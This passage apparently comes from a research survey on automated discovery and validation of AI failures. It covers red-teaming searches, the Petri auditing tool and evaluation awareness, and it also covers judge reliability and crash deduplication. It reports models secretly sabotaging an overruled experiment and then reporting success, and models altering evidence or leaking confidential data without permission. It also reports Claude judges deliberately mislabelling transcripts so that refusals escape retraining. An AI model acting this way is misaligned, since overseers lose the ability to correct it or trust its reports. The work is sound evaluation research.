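The first algorithm, category-level reinforcement learning, trains the category generator to write categories that score highly while the query generator stays fixed. The search can change what the questions are about but can't tune their wording, so they stay natural.

The second algorithm, query-category iteration, doesn't train anything:

1. Write one question from each of 240 random categories, and keep the five that draw the worst answers.
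2. Ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet what the five have in common. Its list of attributes becomes the new category.
3. Write new questions from random subsets of those attributes, and some from fresh random categories. Keep the five worst from the old and new questions together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The subsets help show which attributes matter. If some of the five worst questions were written without the attribute "asks for brief descriptions", the next list will probably omit that attribute. Each search settled quickly and its result depended heavily on the first batch of questions, so the team ran 15 searches in parallel and took the best category overall.

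The team compared both algorithms with random sampling from the category generator, which is roughly like waiting for failures to turn up in ordinary use. Each method could put 102,400 questions to the target. This table gives the average score of the best category found, for two of the target models:

| Target | Principle | Random sampling | Category-level reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
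|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AI supremacy | 2.9 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Illegal activity | −2.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Religious discrimination | −0.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Illegal activity | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Religious discrimination | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Both algorithms beat random sampling in every comparison, on all 12 principles for Llama and on four principles for three other models. Reinforcement learning found the higher-scoring category for 11 of the 12 principles on Llama, but query-category iteration did better when the budget was small.

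These gains are weaker evidence of discovery than they look, because the team ran the comparison without the filter. For the principle against abuse, reinforcement learning's best category on GPT-4.1 Mini scored 9.1, but it had more than ten attributes, including strong profanity in Spanish and explicit instructions to be rude and aggressive. Few people would be surprised that a model insults a user who asks for insults. The table shows that the algorithms are good at raising the score, and an attack success rate measures the same ability. The evidence for discovery is the set of examples from the filtered searches.

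### The categories that surprised their finders

Across seven models, the filtered searches found failures in response to questions that a real user might plausibly ask:

- Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule over or eliminate humanity when asked for a timeline of future technology.
- GPT-4.1 Mini often recommended illegal weapons and other contraband when asked for a short list of prison survival items.
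- Claude Sonnet 4 offered sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses.
- Claude Opus 4.1 suggested insurance fraud and other felonies when asked for business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, a term for trade that is unofficial but legal.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku complained of "aggressive migrants" when asked in Russian about the disadvantages of Paris for tourists.

Some of these failures depend on a combination of attributes. In their summary of the work, Rahn and colleagues report that a question about technological timelines is far more likely to produce talk of AI supremacy if it is in Chinese and asks for an ordered list. Technological timelines are an obvious topic to test, but a tester who asked about them only in English prose might see little wrong and would have no particular reason to suspect the list format.

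The team tested several categories by changing them. For the question about Paris, they had a separate judge model check whether each answer presented migrants as a problem, and about 29% did. They then changed one attribute at a time, such as replacing Russian with Polish or Paris with Rome, and every change they tried lowered the rate.

In another category, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about a childhood in China when asked in Chinese for a casual essay on the Spring Festival. The team removed the request's attributes one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least. They removed the concise wording first, then the requested word count, the language and the casual style, leaving only the topic.

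Such tests show which features of a question make the failure more likely, which helps predict it, but not why those features matter. Rahn and colleagues suspect that developers train models on separate batches of data, each with its own style, and that models learn accidental associations between style and behaviour. This explanation would fit the odd combinations of language and format, but they did not test it.

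It is also debatable whether some of the examples are failures. Casual festival essays are often written in the first person, so the model may have been following the conventions of the genre. Llama 3.1 8B wrote bigoted copy when asked for advertisements that authentically reflected 1950s social attitudes, which is arguably what the user requested. Including felonies in a list of legal business ideas is much more clearly a failure.

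### Petri: auditor, target and judge

The questions in these categories are single opening messages. Many worrying behaviours would appear only over a longer exchange, or when a model has tools and can act. Anthropic launched an open-source program called Petri in October 2025 to test for such behaviours.

A tester starts by writing a seed instruction, a short description in plain language of a situation or behaviour to explore. As Anthropic explains, an auditor model then plans the test, writes the target model's instructions, speaks as the users, invents tools and makes up their results. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores each finished transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy, so that people can find and read the most worrying ones.

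Anthropic first tried 111 seed instructions on 14 models. The seeds covered behaviours such as deceiving users, encouraging delusions, resisting shutdown and seeking power. Average scores for overall misaligned behaviour ran from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic calls this evaluation "very provisional", since 111 scenarios can't cover many unusual cases, but adds that individual findings are informative regardless of how reliable the averages are.

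One recurring behaviour was whistleblowing, in which a model acting for a fictional organisation disclosed apparent wrongdoing without permission. Petri did not discover this behaviour, which Anthropic had already described in its report on the Claude 4 models, but the follow-up tests changed the description of the failure.

In these tests, the model had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and evidence of wrongdoing lay deep in the files. The researchers varied one feature at a time. Three features consistently affected seven models: how much freedom the instructions gave the model to act, whether the organisation's leaders were complicit, and how serious the wrongdoing was. Freedom to act generally mattered most. Without it, for example, GPT-5's average whistleblowing score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05.

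Some models also tried to report "wrongdoing" that plainly hurt nobody. In one scenario a company released clean water into the sea, and in another a confectioner sweetened its products with sugar. Anthropic suggests that the models may be following a familiar story about corporate misconduct more than a consistent aim of preventing harm. That seems plausible for the harmless cases, but it can't be the whole explanation, because more serious wrongdoing led to more reporting. The harmless scenarios are useful because they show that a model will sometimes leak private documents without good reason. If the tests had covered only serious crimes, the reporting might have looked like a reasonable safeguard.

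Petri has since become a standard tool. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a later version developed with the UK AI Security Institute's red team, has over 170 seeds. Petri's scenarios can look artificial to the model under test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) try to measure and reduce this problem in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*.

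### Agents in simulated workplaces

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, used Petri in a way that suits discovery well. They thought of workplaces in which a misbehaving AI agent could do harm, simulated them, and read the transcripts themselves. When a transcript showed something alarming, they studied it in detail before holding the scenario constant and running it 20 times on each of 12 or 13 models to see whether the behaviour recurred, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

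Three scenarios went through this process. In the first, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment that would alter another model, and its managers overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment so that it had no effect, then reported success. In the second, a founder who was closing a company asked an agent for help with tasks that concealed a $35,000 payment to himself. In the third, an assistant at Anthropic found that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result, and the company's leaders told the assistant to drop the matter.

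| Scenario | Behaviour counted | Highest count | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overruled objection | Secretly changing the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | Kimi K2.6, 1 of 20; ten models, none |
| Company closure | Altering records that could be evidence against the founder | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | Ten models, 1 to 19 of 20; two models, none |
| Misleading safety result | Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models, 1 of 20; six models, none |

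Lynch and colleagues warn against using these counts to rank models. Twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but they leave a wide margin of error. With the type of 95% interval they use, a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 16%. More seriously, they tried each scenario on a few models and adjusted it until something interesting happened. Much of the work on the first scenario used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model with a low count may be safer, or it may fail in a slightly different scenario that they didn't test.

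The counts also leave out some of what the researchers found by reading. Some of the company closure runs failed in the opposite direction. In one, GPT-5.5 worked out that the founder was hiding money and warned the investors from his own laptop after he had told it to stop acting. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models, it should have refused instead. A test that counted only altered records would have passed this run, and a developer who responded to the count by making models more hostile to fraud might well have made unauthorized warnings like this one more likely.

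In the third scenario, the behaviour counted was different from the one that made the case notable. After finding its own routes out of the company blocked, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a frightened junior employee the evidence, explained how she could disclose it, and helped her write the message she eventually posted. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported this as Claude disobeying Anthropic's chief executive, whom the scenario simulated. Lynch and colleagues think it was reasonable for the model to raise its concern inside the company, but object to what it did afterwards. They had no reliable automated judge for this kind of coaching, since each step can look reasonable by itself, so they counted direct disclosures by the model. Opus 4.5 made none in 20 runs of the final version of the scenario.

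### Judges that mislabel what they read

While reviewing transcripts from earlier audits, the study's researchers also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, had mislabeled some Claude models that stopped or delayed experiments designed to harm fictional AI systems. They then tested this in a controlled experiment.

The experiment used 18 transcripts in which a model refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, for example by declining to help with mass surveillance. Each judge had to say whether the model had complied, and the right answer was always no. In one condition, the prompt stated that developers would use transcripts marked "non-compliant" to train such behaviour out of future models. In another, the prompt stated the same about transcripts marked "compliant". A third condition left out the sentence about consequences. Each judge gave 90 verdicts per condition.

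Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of verdicts when the right one would have trained the refusals away. The error rate fell to 17% when the consequence was reversed and 28% when the prompt mentioned no consequence. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut the rate from 74% to 3%. Since the transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, the stated use of the label must have caused the difference. In some reasoning transcripts, the judge identified the refusal and then chose the wrong label because of what the right one would do.

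Judges from other companies were wrong in 1% to 14% of verdicts in the first condition. This doesn't show that they are more reliable in general, because the researchers had chosen refusals about issues that Claude models tend to care about. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the Claude judges' error rates to between 7% and 23%, although several of them then often refused to give a label. Even with an explicit option to decline, some still chose the wrong label in up to 27% of verdicts.

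The same thing happened when Petri's auditor had to label the conversation it had just conducted. With Claude Opus 4.6 as auditor, all ten labels were wrong when the correct label would have led to training that removed the refusal. When the consequence was reversed, three auditor models made no errors in 30 runs. This is a problem for automated discovery because a search can only report what its judge flags. A judge that shares the target's objection to an instruction may miss the transcripts in which the target acted on that objection.

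### How much the designers had supplied

The 12 human-written principles used in abstractive red-teaming determined which kinds of wrongdoing the search could find. A model that gave dangerously wrong doses of medicine would have scored well on nearly all the principles. The generators also learned from opening messages in public chats, so the search could not reach failures that need a long conversation or tool access.

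Within those limits, the search could select any questions that trigger a violation, and Rahn and colleagues report that it found categories they "didn't anticipate". They are probably right that a person would not have found many of these by hand. Twenty languages, twenty formats and a thousand topics already make 400,000 combinations, and nothing obvious singles out Chinese, numbered lists and technology. But it is easy to call a result surprising once it is known. A better test would be to have people who know the models write down in advance where they expect failures, then check how many of the search's categories they missed.

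Petri's seeds restrict a search more directly, since many of them name the behaviour to look for. *AlphaPetri* proposes having an AI system write the seeds, and reports that these performed as well as human-written seeds in a small pilot. AI-written seeds could make audits cheaper, but the pilot result is not evidence that they find things people would have missed.

The coaching case falls in between. Lynch and colleagues built the scenario to see what a model would do when told to drop a legitimate concern, so they had leaks in mind. But they told the auditor never to suggest outside disclosure, and none of the simulated colleagues proposed it. The model came up with the plan to work through the employee, although the scenario visibly included an external audit team and a channel shared with other companies.

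The mislabelling is the finding most likely to have been unanticipated. The audits were testing the models in the transcripts, and no score measured the judge's honesty. The researchers found the mislabelling by reading the judge's work. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 models for *AuditBench* to test whether auditors can find behaviours that nobody has described to them.

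Reading every transcript soon becomes impractical, however. The three workplace scenarios alone produced 760 transcripts in their final runs. Petri usually has a judge pick out the most worrying ones, so a failure outside the dimensions it scores may get a low score and go unread. Testers could reduce this risk by also reading a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts.

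## Checking that a reported failure is real

A search ends with a list of outputs that its oracle flagged as failures. Some of the flags are wrong, and with a good oracle most of them can still be wrong. False findings arise in several ways, and each needs its own check:

| Why the finding is false | Check |
|---|---|
| The oracle made a mistake | Apply a different oracle, and have people read a sample of the flags |
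| The search found inputs that fool the oracle | Use an oracle that played no part in the search |
| The result does not repeat | Run the same input again, many times |
| The test scene is too artificial to matter | Make the scene more realistic and see whether the failure persists |
| The pattern is the most striking of thousands | Test it on fresh cases, or use statistics designed for adaptive testing |

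### Base rates

Suppose a search produces 100,000 candidates, of which 10 are real failures. A judge model catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 9 real failures and about 100 harmless candidates, so only about 8% of the flagged candidates are real failures. There are so many harmless candidates that even a 0.1% error rate produces more false flags than true ones.

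A judge can have this problem and still be highly accurate. The judge in the example is right about 99.90% of the candidates, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99%. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 89% detection accuracy for a system that found 47 validated vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B. Readers can't work out from the accuracy figure alone what share of the system's flags were real, so it matters that experts also audited a sample.

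The rate of false flags is more useful, but confirming that it is low takes many examples. To show with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless outputs, a tester needs about 3,000 outputs known to be harmless, and the judge must flag none of them.

Suppose a second judge, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, checks the 109 flags. On average it keeps 8.1 of the 9 real failures and 0.1 of the 100 false ones. About 99% of the remaining flags are then real, but the second check discards about one real failure.

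Rechecking flags with a second judge works only if the two judges make different mistakes. If the second judge repeats 60 of the first one's 100 false flags, about 68 flags remain and only 12% of them are real.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

An overlap of 60% is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. On RewardBench, a standard collection of such pairs, the models averaged 92% accuracy, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate $p$ and error correlation $\rho$, then

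$$P(\text{B is wrong} \mid \text{A is wrong}) = p + \rho(1 - p) = 0.08 + 0.56 \times 0.92 \approx 0.60.$$

It would be 0.08 if the errors were independent. The three models come from different companies, so changing supplier doesn't solve the problem. Their average accuracy on pairs from a safety dataset was only 71%, and a majority vote among them was 68% accurate.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. A panel of $n$ judges with average error correlation $\rho$ carries about as much information as

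$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models that had to decide how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it contradicts it. This gives $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the models' errors may be defensible.

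Dissimilar judges share fewer mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models are wrong more often, and the panel of eleven reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

### Searches that exploit the judge

These studies gave the judges ordinary text. A judge's false flags matter more in a search, which tries many inputs and keeps whatever the judge flags. Suppose a model never misbehaves and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its answers. If a search makes 10,000 attempts at one harmful request, the chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one answer, and the search therefore reports a success, is $1 - 0.999^{10{,}000}$, or more than 99.99%.

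The *Best-of-N* attack sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and selects the answer that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared it with other attacks, using 6,642 human labels to check the judges. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared strongest, but it was the weakest after a correction for false flags. Another attack uses the judge's verdicts to guide each change to the prompt, so it can exploit the judge's weaknesses even more directly. As the attacks progressed, people did not rate the answers as noticeably more harmful.

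The same study tested four published safety judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Their accuracy averaged under 60%, and for one combination of judge, attack and model it was 45%. A judge that is 50% accurate on a balanced sample flags harmless answers as often as harmful ones. Using such a judge as the second one in the earlier example would leave the share of real failures at 8%.

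These scores probably understate how well the judges do on ordinary text. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged, so each harmless answer in the sample had been wrongly flagged by at least one judge. The four judges are also older and smaller than the best current models. But a second judge in a real search gets the same kind of material, because it checks only what the first one flagged. In another test, one judge's accuracy fell to 17% on answers that all the other judges had got wrong.

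The safest check is therefore an oracle that works differently from the one guiding the search. Shihab and Afrin, for example, compared final answers by exact match while their search exploited a reward model. Often no program can check harmful text this way, and people have to read a random sample of the flagged answers. If the reported success rate is 80% and a quarter of the sampled answers are real failures, a better estimate is 20%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first.

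### Repeating, shrinking and comparing

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a failure once and not again. A tester should rerun the judge on the same answer and the target on the same prompt. If the judge's verdict changes, the judge is unreliable. If the target's answer changes, the failure may be real but rare. A failure with a 5% chance per run has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 reruns, so a few clean runs don't disprove it. Failures in a simulator are easier to check when it can replay a run exactly, as Lee and colleagues did with ACAS X by reusing the random seeds.

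Once a tester can reproduce a failure, they can shrink the input to the part needed to trigger it. The usual method, which programmers call delta debugging, removes a piece of the input, runs the test again, and leaves the piece out if the failure still occurs. When no more pieces of that size can be removed without losing the failure, it tries smaller ones.

Suppose a prompt has eight sentences and the model fails only when sentences 3 and 7 are both present. Neither half of the prompt causes the failure by itself, so the tester tries removing two sentences at a time. The model still fails after sentences 1 and 2 are removed, and then 5 and 6. The tester then tries removing single sentences, which eliminates 4 and 8. Sentences 3 and 7 are both necessary, because removing either one stops the failure.

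If the failure is random, each of these steps takes several runs. A prompt that fails 30% of the time will give ten clean runs in a row about 3% of the time, which could lead a tester to keep a sentence that doesn't contribute to the failure. The shortened input can also trigger a different failure, so the tester should check for the original behaviour, not just for any flag.

A negative control is a test in which the failure should not occur. Suppose a judge flags a chatbot for revealing someone's address. The tester can replace the address with that of a public library and change nothing else. If the judge flags this version too, it is probably reacting to the format or topic. Controls can also correct an explanation, as when Shihab and Afrin found that empty filler worked as well as convincing padding.

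Some findings still need an expert to read them. Wei and colleagues' examples of data exfiltration include realistic but fabricated personal records, which the model produced after prompts with claims of authority and a research purpose. They argue that convincing fake records can mislead people and help with misuse. That is reasonable, but a developer who read "data exfiltration" as a leak of training data would look for the wrong fault. In another case, the model discussed behaving differently when unmonitored, and Wei and colleagues are careful not to infer a hidden intention from a single transcript.

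### Testing until something turns up

Even with a perfect judge, a search can find patterns that exist only by chance. Suppose a model fails on 15% of questions in every category, and a search tries 20 questions in each of 1,000 categories. About 22 categories will show seven or more failures, a rate of at least 35%. The simplest check is to ask 20 new questions in each of those 22 categories. Each has about a 2% chance of showing seven or more failures again, so probably none will.

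Fresh cases are expensive if an expert has to grade each answer. Testers therefore often choose the next case based on the last result and stop when they think they have seen enough. Ordinary p-values aren't valid when testing is done this way. A p-value is the probability, if nothing is wrong, that a plan fixed in advance would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A tester who recalculates it after every case and stops when it falls below 0.05 has another chance of a false alarm each time, and with unlimited cases is certain to get one eventually.

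Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, replace the p-value with a running bet. The hypothesis under test is that the system's accuracy is at least $q$ on every group of inputs that makes up at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the reference distribution. Before each test, the auditor picks any such group and draws a random input from it. The score $Y_k$ is 1 if the system answers correctly and 0 if it fails. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, which after $t$ tests has become

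$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{p(Y_k;\, q - \delta)}{p(Y_k;\, q)}, \qquad p(1; \gamma) = \gamma, \quad p(0; \gamma) = 1 - \gamma,$$

where the auditor fixes $\delta$ beforehand. If $E_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$, the auditor concludes that a failing group exists. For a 5% error rate the threshold is 20.

If $q = 0.85$ and $\delta = 0.25$, each failure multiplies the stake by $0.40/0.15 \approx 2.67$ and each correct answer by $0.60/0.85 \approx 0.71$. Five failures in ten cases bring the stake to 23.6, which is enough to reject the hypothesis.

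The auditor can stop at any time because the bet has no expected profit if the system is sound. With an accuracy of exactly 0.85, the average multiplier is $0.85 \times (0.60/0.85) + 0.15 \times (0.40/0.15) = 1$, and with a higher accuracy it is below 1. No choice of groups or stopping time can change that. By Ville's inequality, the total then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. But the auditor must keep a single running total. Restarting at 1 after each disappointing group and reporting only the best run would bring back the original problem.

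An auditor may lose much of the stake while still learning where to look, so Zhou and colleagues tested a version that spreads the stake over many possible starting points. It also replaces the fixed value $q - \delta$ with an estimate updated from earlier results. They simulated a model that did badly on chemistry, using 448 difficult science questions and at most 250 tests per audit. This version detected the failing group more often than the simpler bets did, and adaptive auditors did much better than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. An auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases. When the simulated model had no failing group, no method reported one.

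They also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. With $q$ set at 0.83, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told in advance which they were.

The guarantee depends on drawing inputs at random within each group. An auditor who picks the hardest question in a group could get the test to confirm a weakness even though the group's average is fine, so the method suits broad categories better than finely tuned prompts. In the experiments, a group also had to make up at least 5% of inputs, which excludes most rare failures. The method also assumes that every score is correct, so if a judge wrongly marks good answers as failures, the test will confirm a weakness that does not exist.

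Zhou and colleagues also provide a test for when a system passes an audit. Passing means only that this auditor did not settle on a failing group. It supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor would eventually find any failing group that exists. Auditors with fixed plans often passed simulated models that had a failing group.

### Models that recognise a test

A developer can learn little from a real, repeatable failure if the scene that produced it would never arise in ordinary use. Capable models often recognise such scenes as tests. The usual worry is that they then behave better, which hides failures. A model might also treat an obviously staged scene as fiction and misbehave because it is playing the villain.

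Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced two ways to make Petri's simulated conversations more realistic. A classifier checks each step the auditor model takes and, if the step seems implausible, requests a rewrite before it reaches the target. The developers also revised the seed instructions by hand. They added specific names and places, removed statements that nobody was supervising the model, and moved opportunities to misbehave to later in the conversation. They kept features that a test needs, such as access to sensitive information, even though these can also look suspicious.

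Anthropic ran the new version on ten models. For Claude models, the classifier and the revised seeds together reduced the rate of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. A reduction of that size would take a model that recognised the test in 40% of conversations down to about 21%. The classifier alone reduced the rate by 37.2%, and the revised seeds alone by 21.7%. The developers tried to reduce cases in which a model states in its reasoning that it is being tested, and they have no firm evidence about how much the changes affect suspicions that a model doesn't express.

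Making Petri's scenarios more realistic left the rate of misbehaviour about the same for most models, which is some evidence that clumsy staging was not the main cause of its earlier findings. However, unrequested drastic action became less common in several models. Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests that some models missed or ignored the opportunities to misbehave, which now lay among mundane material. The added realism therefore probably made the test weaker as well as less obvious, and the drop is not good evidence that the earlier cases were artefacts.

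### When checking costs more than finding

All these checks take time, and AI has made it much easier to produce reports than to assess them. The maintainers of curl, a program with billions of installations that transfers data over the internet, have documented this effect. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the project was receiving three or four security reports a week. Assessing each one took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven people on the security team.

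Many of the AI-written reports at that time were fabricated. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one that blamed a nonexistent function and included a fake debugging session for a crash that never happened. In a talk in early 2026, Stenberg estimated that such reports accounted for 30% to 70% of submissions. The curl project had asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities.

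The invented reports then almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the change to March, and Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) confirms that it has held since the spring. Reports now often come with a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce. But the workload grew, and in May Stenberg said he was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate (quoted in Willison, 2026). His weekly update of October 24, 2026 describes about ten new reports a day for several days running.

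A batch of reports from November shows how hard it is to define a "valid" report. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes 45 supposed vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service sent in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports described real defects, but only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities as claimed. This is partly because the project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. Earlier in the year, about 43% of vulnerability reports had turned out to describe ordinary bugs.

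Better reports can take longer to check. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to understand a plausible one before deciding whether an attacker could use the flaw. According to Stenberg's slides, fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. The slides also include an example from Contrast Security, a vendor, in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assuming each finding takes an engineer half an hour to review, which is optimistic judging by curl's experience, reviewing them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

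Other open-source projects are under strain too. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey which found that poor AI-generated submissions affect the largest projects most, and that their maintainers rank burnout as their top concern. Since October 26, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity problems in public, which gives up some secrecy so that outsiders can help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains the change.

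A program's maintainers have less checking to do when the people who run a search also check its output. Engineers at the security company Aisle spent about a year examining curl with AI tools, and their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else has found in it. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, attributes this to accurate findings backed by skilled people, who also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code.

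## Deciding whether a failure is a new type

A real failure isn't necessarily a new one. In fuzzing, for example, a single bug can cause thousands of crashes. *SoK* (2026), a study of the American defence agency DARPA's contest for programs that find and repair vulnerabilities unaided, mentions a finalist whose system produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for one vulnerability. Someone has to group related failures and check whether any group is new before saying what a search has discovered.

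### Stack hashes

When a program crashes, the computer can list the functions that were running, starting with the one that crashed, then the function that called it, and so on. This list is the call stack. A common way to group crashes is to turn the top few entries, usually three to five, into a short code called the stack hash, and count crashes with the same hash as the same bug.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) uses a small example to show how grouping crashes by a hash of the top call stack entries can overcount or undercount bugs. Functions `f` and `g` both call `format`, which has a bug that corrupts a piece of text. `format` passes the text to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, which crashes. A hash of the top three entries correctly treats the crashes that began in `f` and `g` as one bug. A hash of the top five also includes `f` or `g`, so it counts the bug twice. If another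 faulty function also corrupts text before calling `prepare`, a hash of the top two entries merges two different bugs, because it contains only `output` and `prepare`.

Stack hashing assumes that similar crashes come from similar bugs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, reported that nobody seemed to have tested this assumption directly. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, published the same year, tested it on an old version of cxxfilt, a program that turns a compiler's internal names for C++ functions into readable ones. Its developers had since fixed most of the bugs. The researchers built 812 versions of the program from its change history and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on every one. If an input stopped causing a crash after a particular change, they attributed it to the bug that the change fixed.

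A change can also hide a crash without fixing the error that caused it, so the researchers used memory checkers and treated any error report as a crash. They read every change that stopped a crash, and split one large batch of changes into five separate fixes.

Almost all the crashes came from nine bugs. Hashing the top three stack entries produced 595 groups for those nine bugs, about 66 per bug. The fuzzer's own rule, which compares paths through the code, classified more than 57,000 crashes as unique.

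Counting one bug as two wastes time, but counting two as one can lose a discovery. About 16% of the hashes matched more than one bug. The most common bug accounted for 31,103 inputs and the rarest for only two, and both of the rarest bug's hashes also matched crashes from other bugs. A tester who kept one crash per hash could easily have missed it. People who sort crashes by hand also mistake two bugs for one. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes a set of about 1,600 crashes, mostly from one easily triggered bug, in which a later review found a second bug that the original testers had missed.

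### A fix as ground truth

The cxxfilt experiment groups crashes by root cause, the defect in the code that produces them. Two crashes have the same cause if one fix stops both, provided the fix is minimal and doesn't repair anything else. This is probably the best definition available, but a tester usually has to sort the crashes before anyone has fixed the defects.

AI-written patches partly solve this problem. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a system that reruns each new crash on versions of the program with the patches it has already written. If a patch stops the crash, the system files the crash as a duplicate. Otherwise it writes a new patch, then checks whether that patch also stops any crashes still waiting or makes an earlier patch unnecessary. Four of the seven finalists in the DARPA contest used a related method, looking for the smallest set of patches that would stop every known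 crash.

The requirement that a fix be minimal is the weak point, because an AI system may stop a crash by deleting the function that crashes, or write what PatchIsland calls a "superman patch", which repairs several bugs at once. For example, a patch that made an image decoder reject every file over one kilobyte would stop most of the decoder's crashes, and the system would report all of those crashes as one bug.

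### Grouping crashes with language models

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compare crashes by the meaning of the text they produce. The model converts each crash's stack trace and memory-checker report into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar. A clustering algorithm then looks for dense groups of embeddings. The researchers tested the method on over 300,000 crashing inputs from 14 programs with 50 known bugs.

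To score a grouping, let $L_i$ be the crashes that bug $i$ causes, $C_j$ the crashes in group $j$, and $N$ the total number of crashes. Then

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_i |L_i \cap C_j|, \qquad \text{inverse purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j |L_i \cap C_j|.$$

Purity falls when a group mixes several bugs, and inverse purity falls when one bug is spread over several groups. The F-measure combines the two concerns in a single score. These are the averages over the 14 programs, in percent:

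| Method | What it compares | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashwalk | Stack hashes | 98 | 69 | 76 |
| DeFault | Blocks of code associated with crashing | 82 | 97 | 82 |
| Igor | Simplified maps of each run through the code | 78 | 83 | 72 |
| GPTrace | Embeddings of stacks and error reports | 98 | 94 | 94 |

GPTrace is clearly the best of these for a developer with a backlog. But the scores weight every crash equally, so they are a poor guide for someone looking for rare types. Suppose 97 of 100 crashes come from one bug and three from another. Putting all 100 in one group hides the rarer bug but still gives a purity of 97%, an inverse purity of 100% and an F-measure of 96%. Something similar happened with xmllint, an XML checker with eight known bugs in the test. GPTrace sorted its crashes into 22 groups and scored 68, while DeFault put them all in one group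 and scored 75.

When several groupings look about equally good, GPTrace picks the one with the fewest groups. Herter and colleagues argue that an overlooked bug will probably resurface once developers have fixed the others. That makes sense for software that developers continually fix and fuzz again, but it is riskier for a failure that appeared twice in a long, resource-intensive search.

Other tools have a language model work out the cause. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports a system that reduced 1,098 crash reports to 128 candidate bugs, 102 of which people confirmed. In eight of the 26 rejected cases, the system had misidentified the root cause. The system in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) has three language models vote on whether two crash reports describe the same vulnerability. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are weaker evidence than three independent judgments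 would be.

### Distance from known examples

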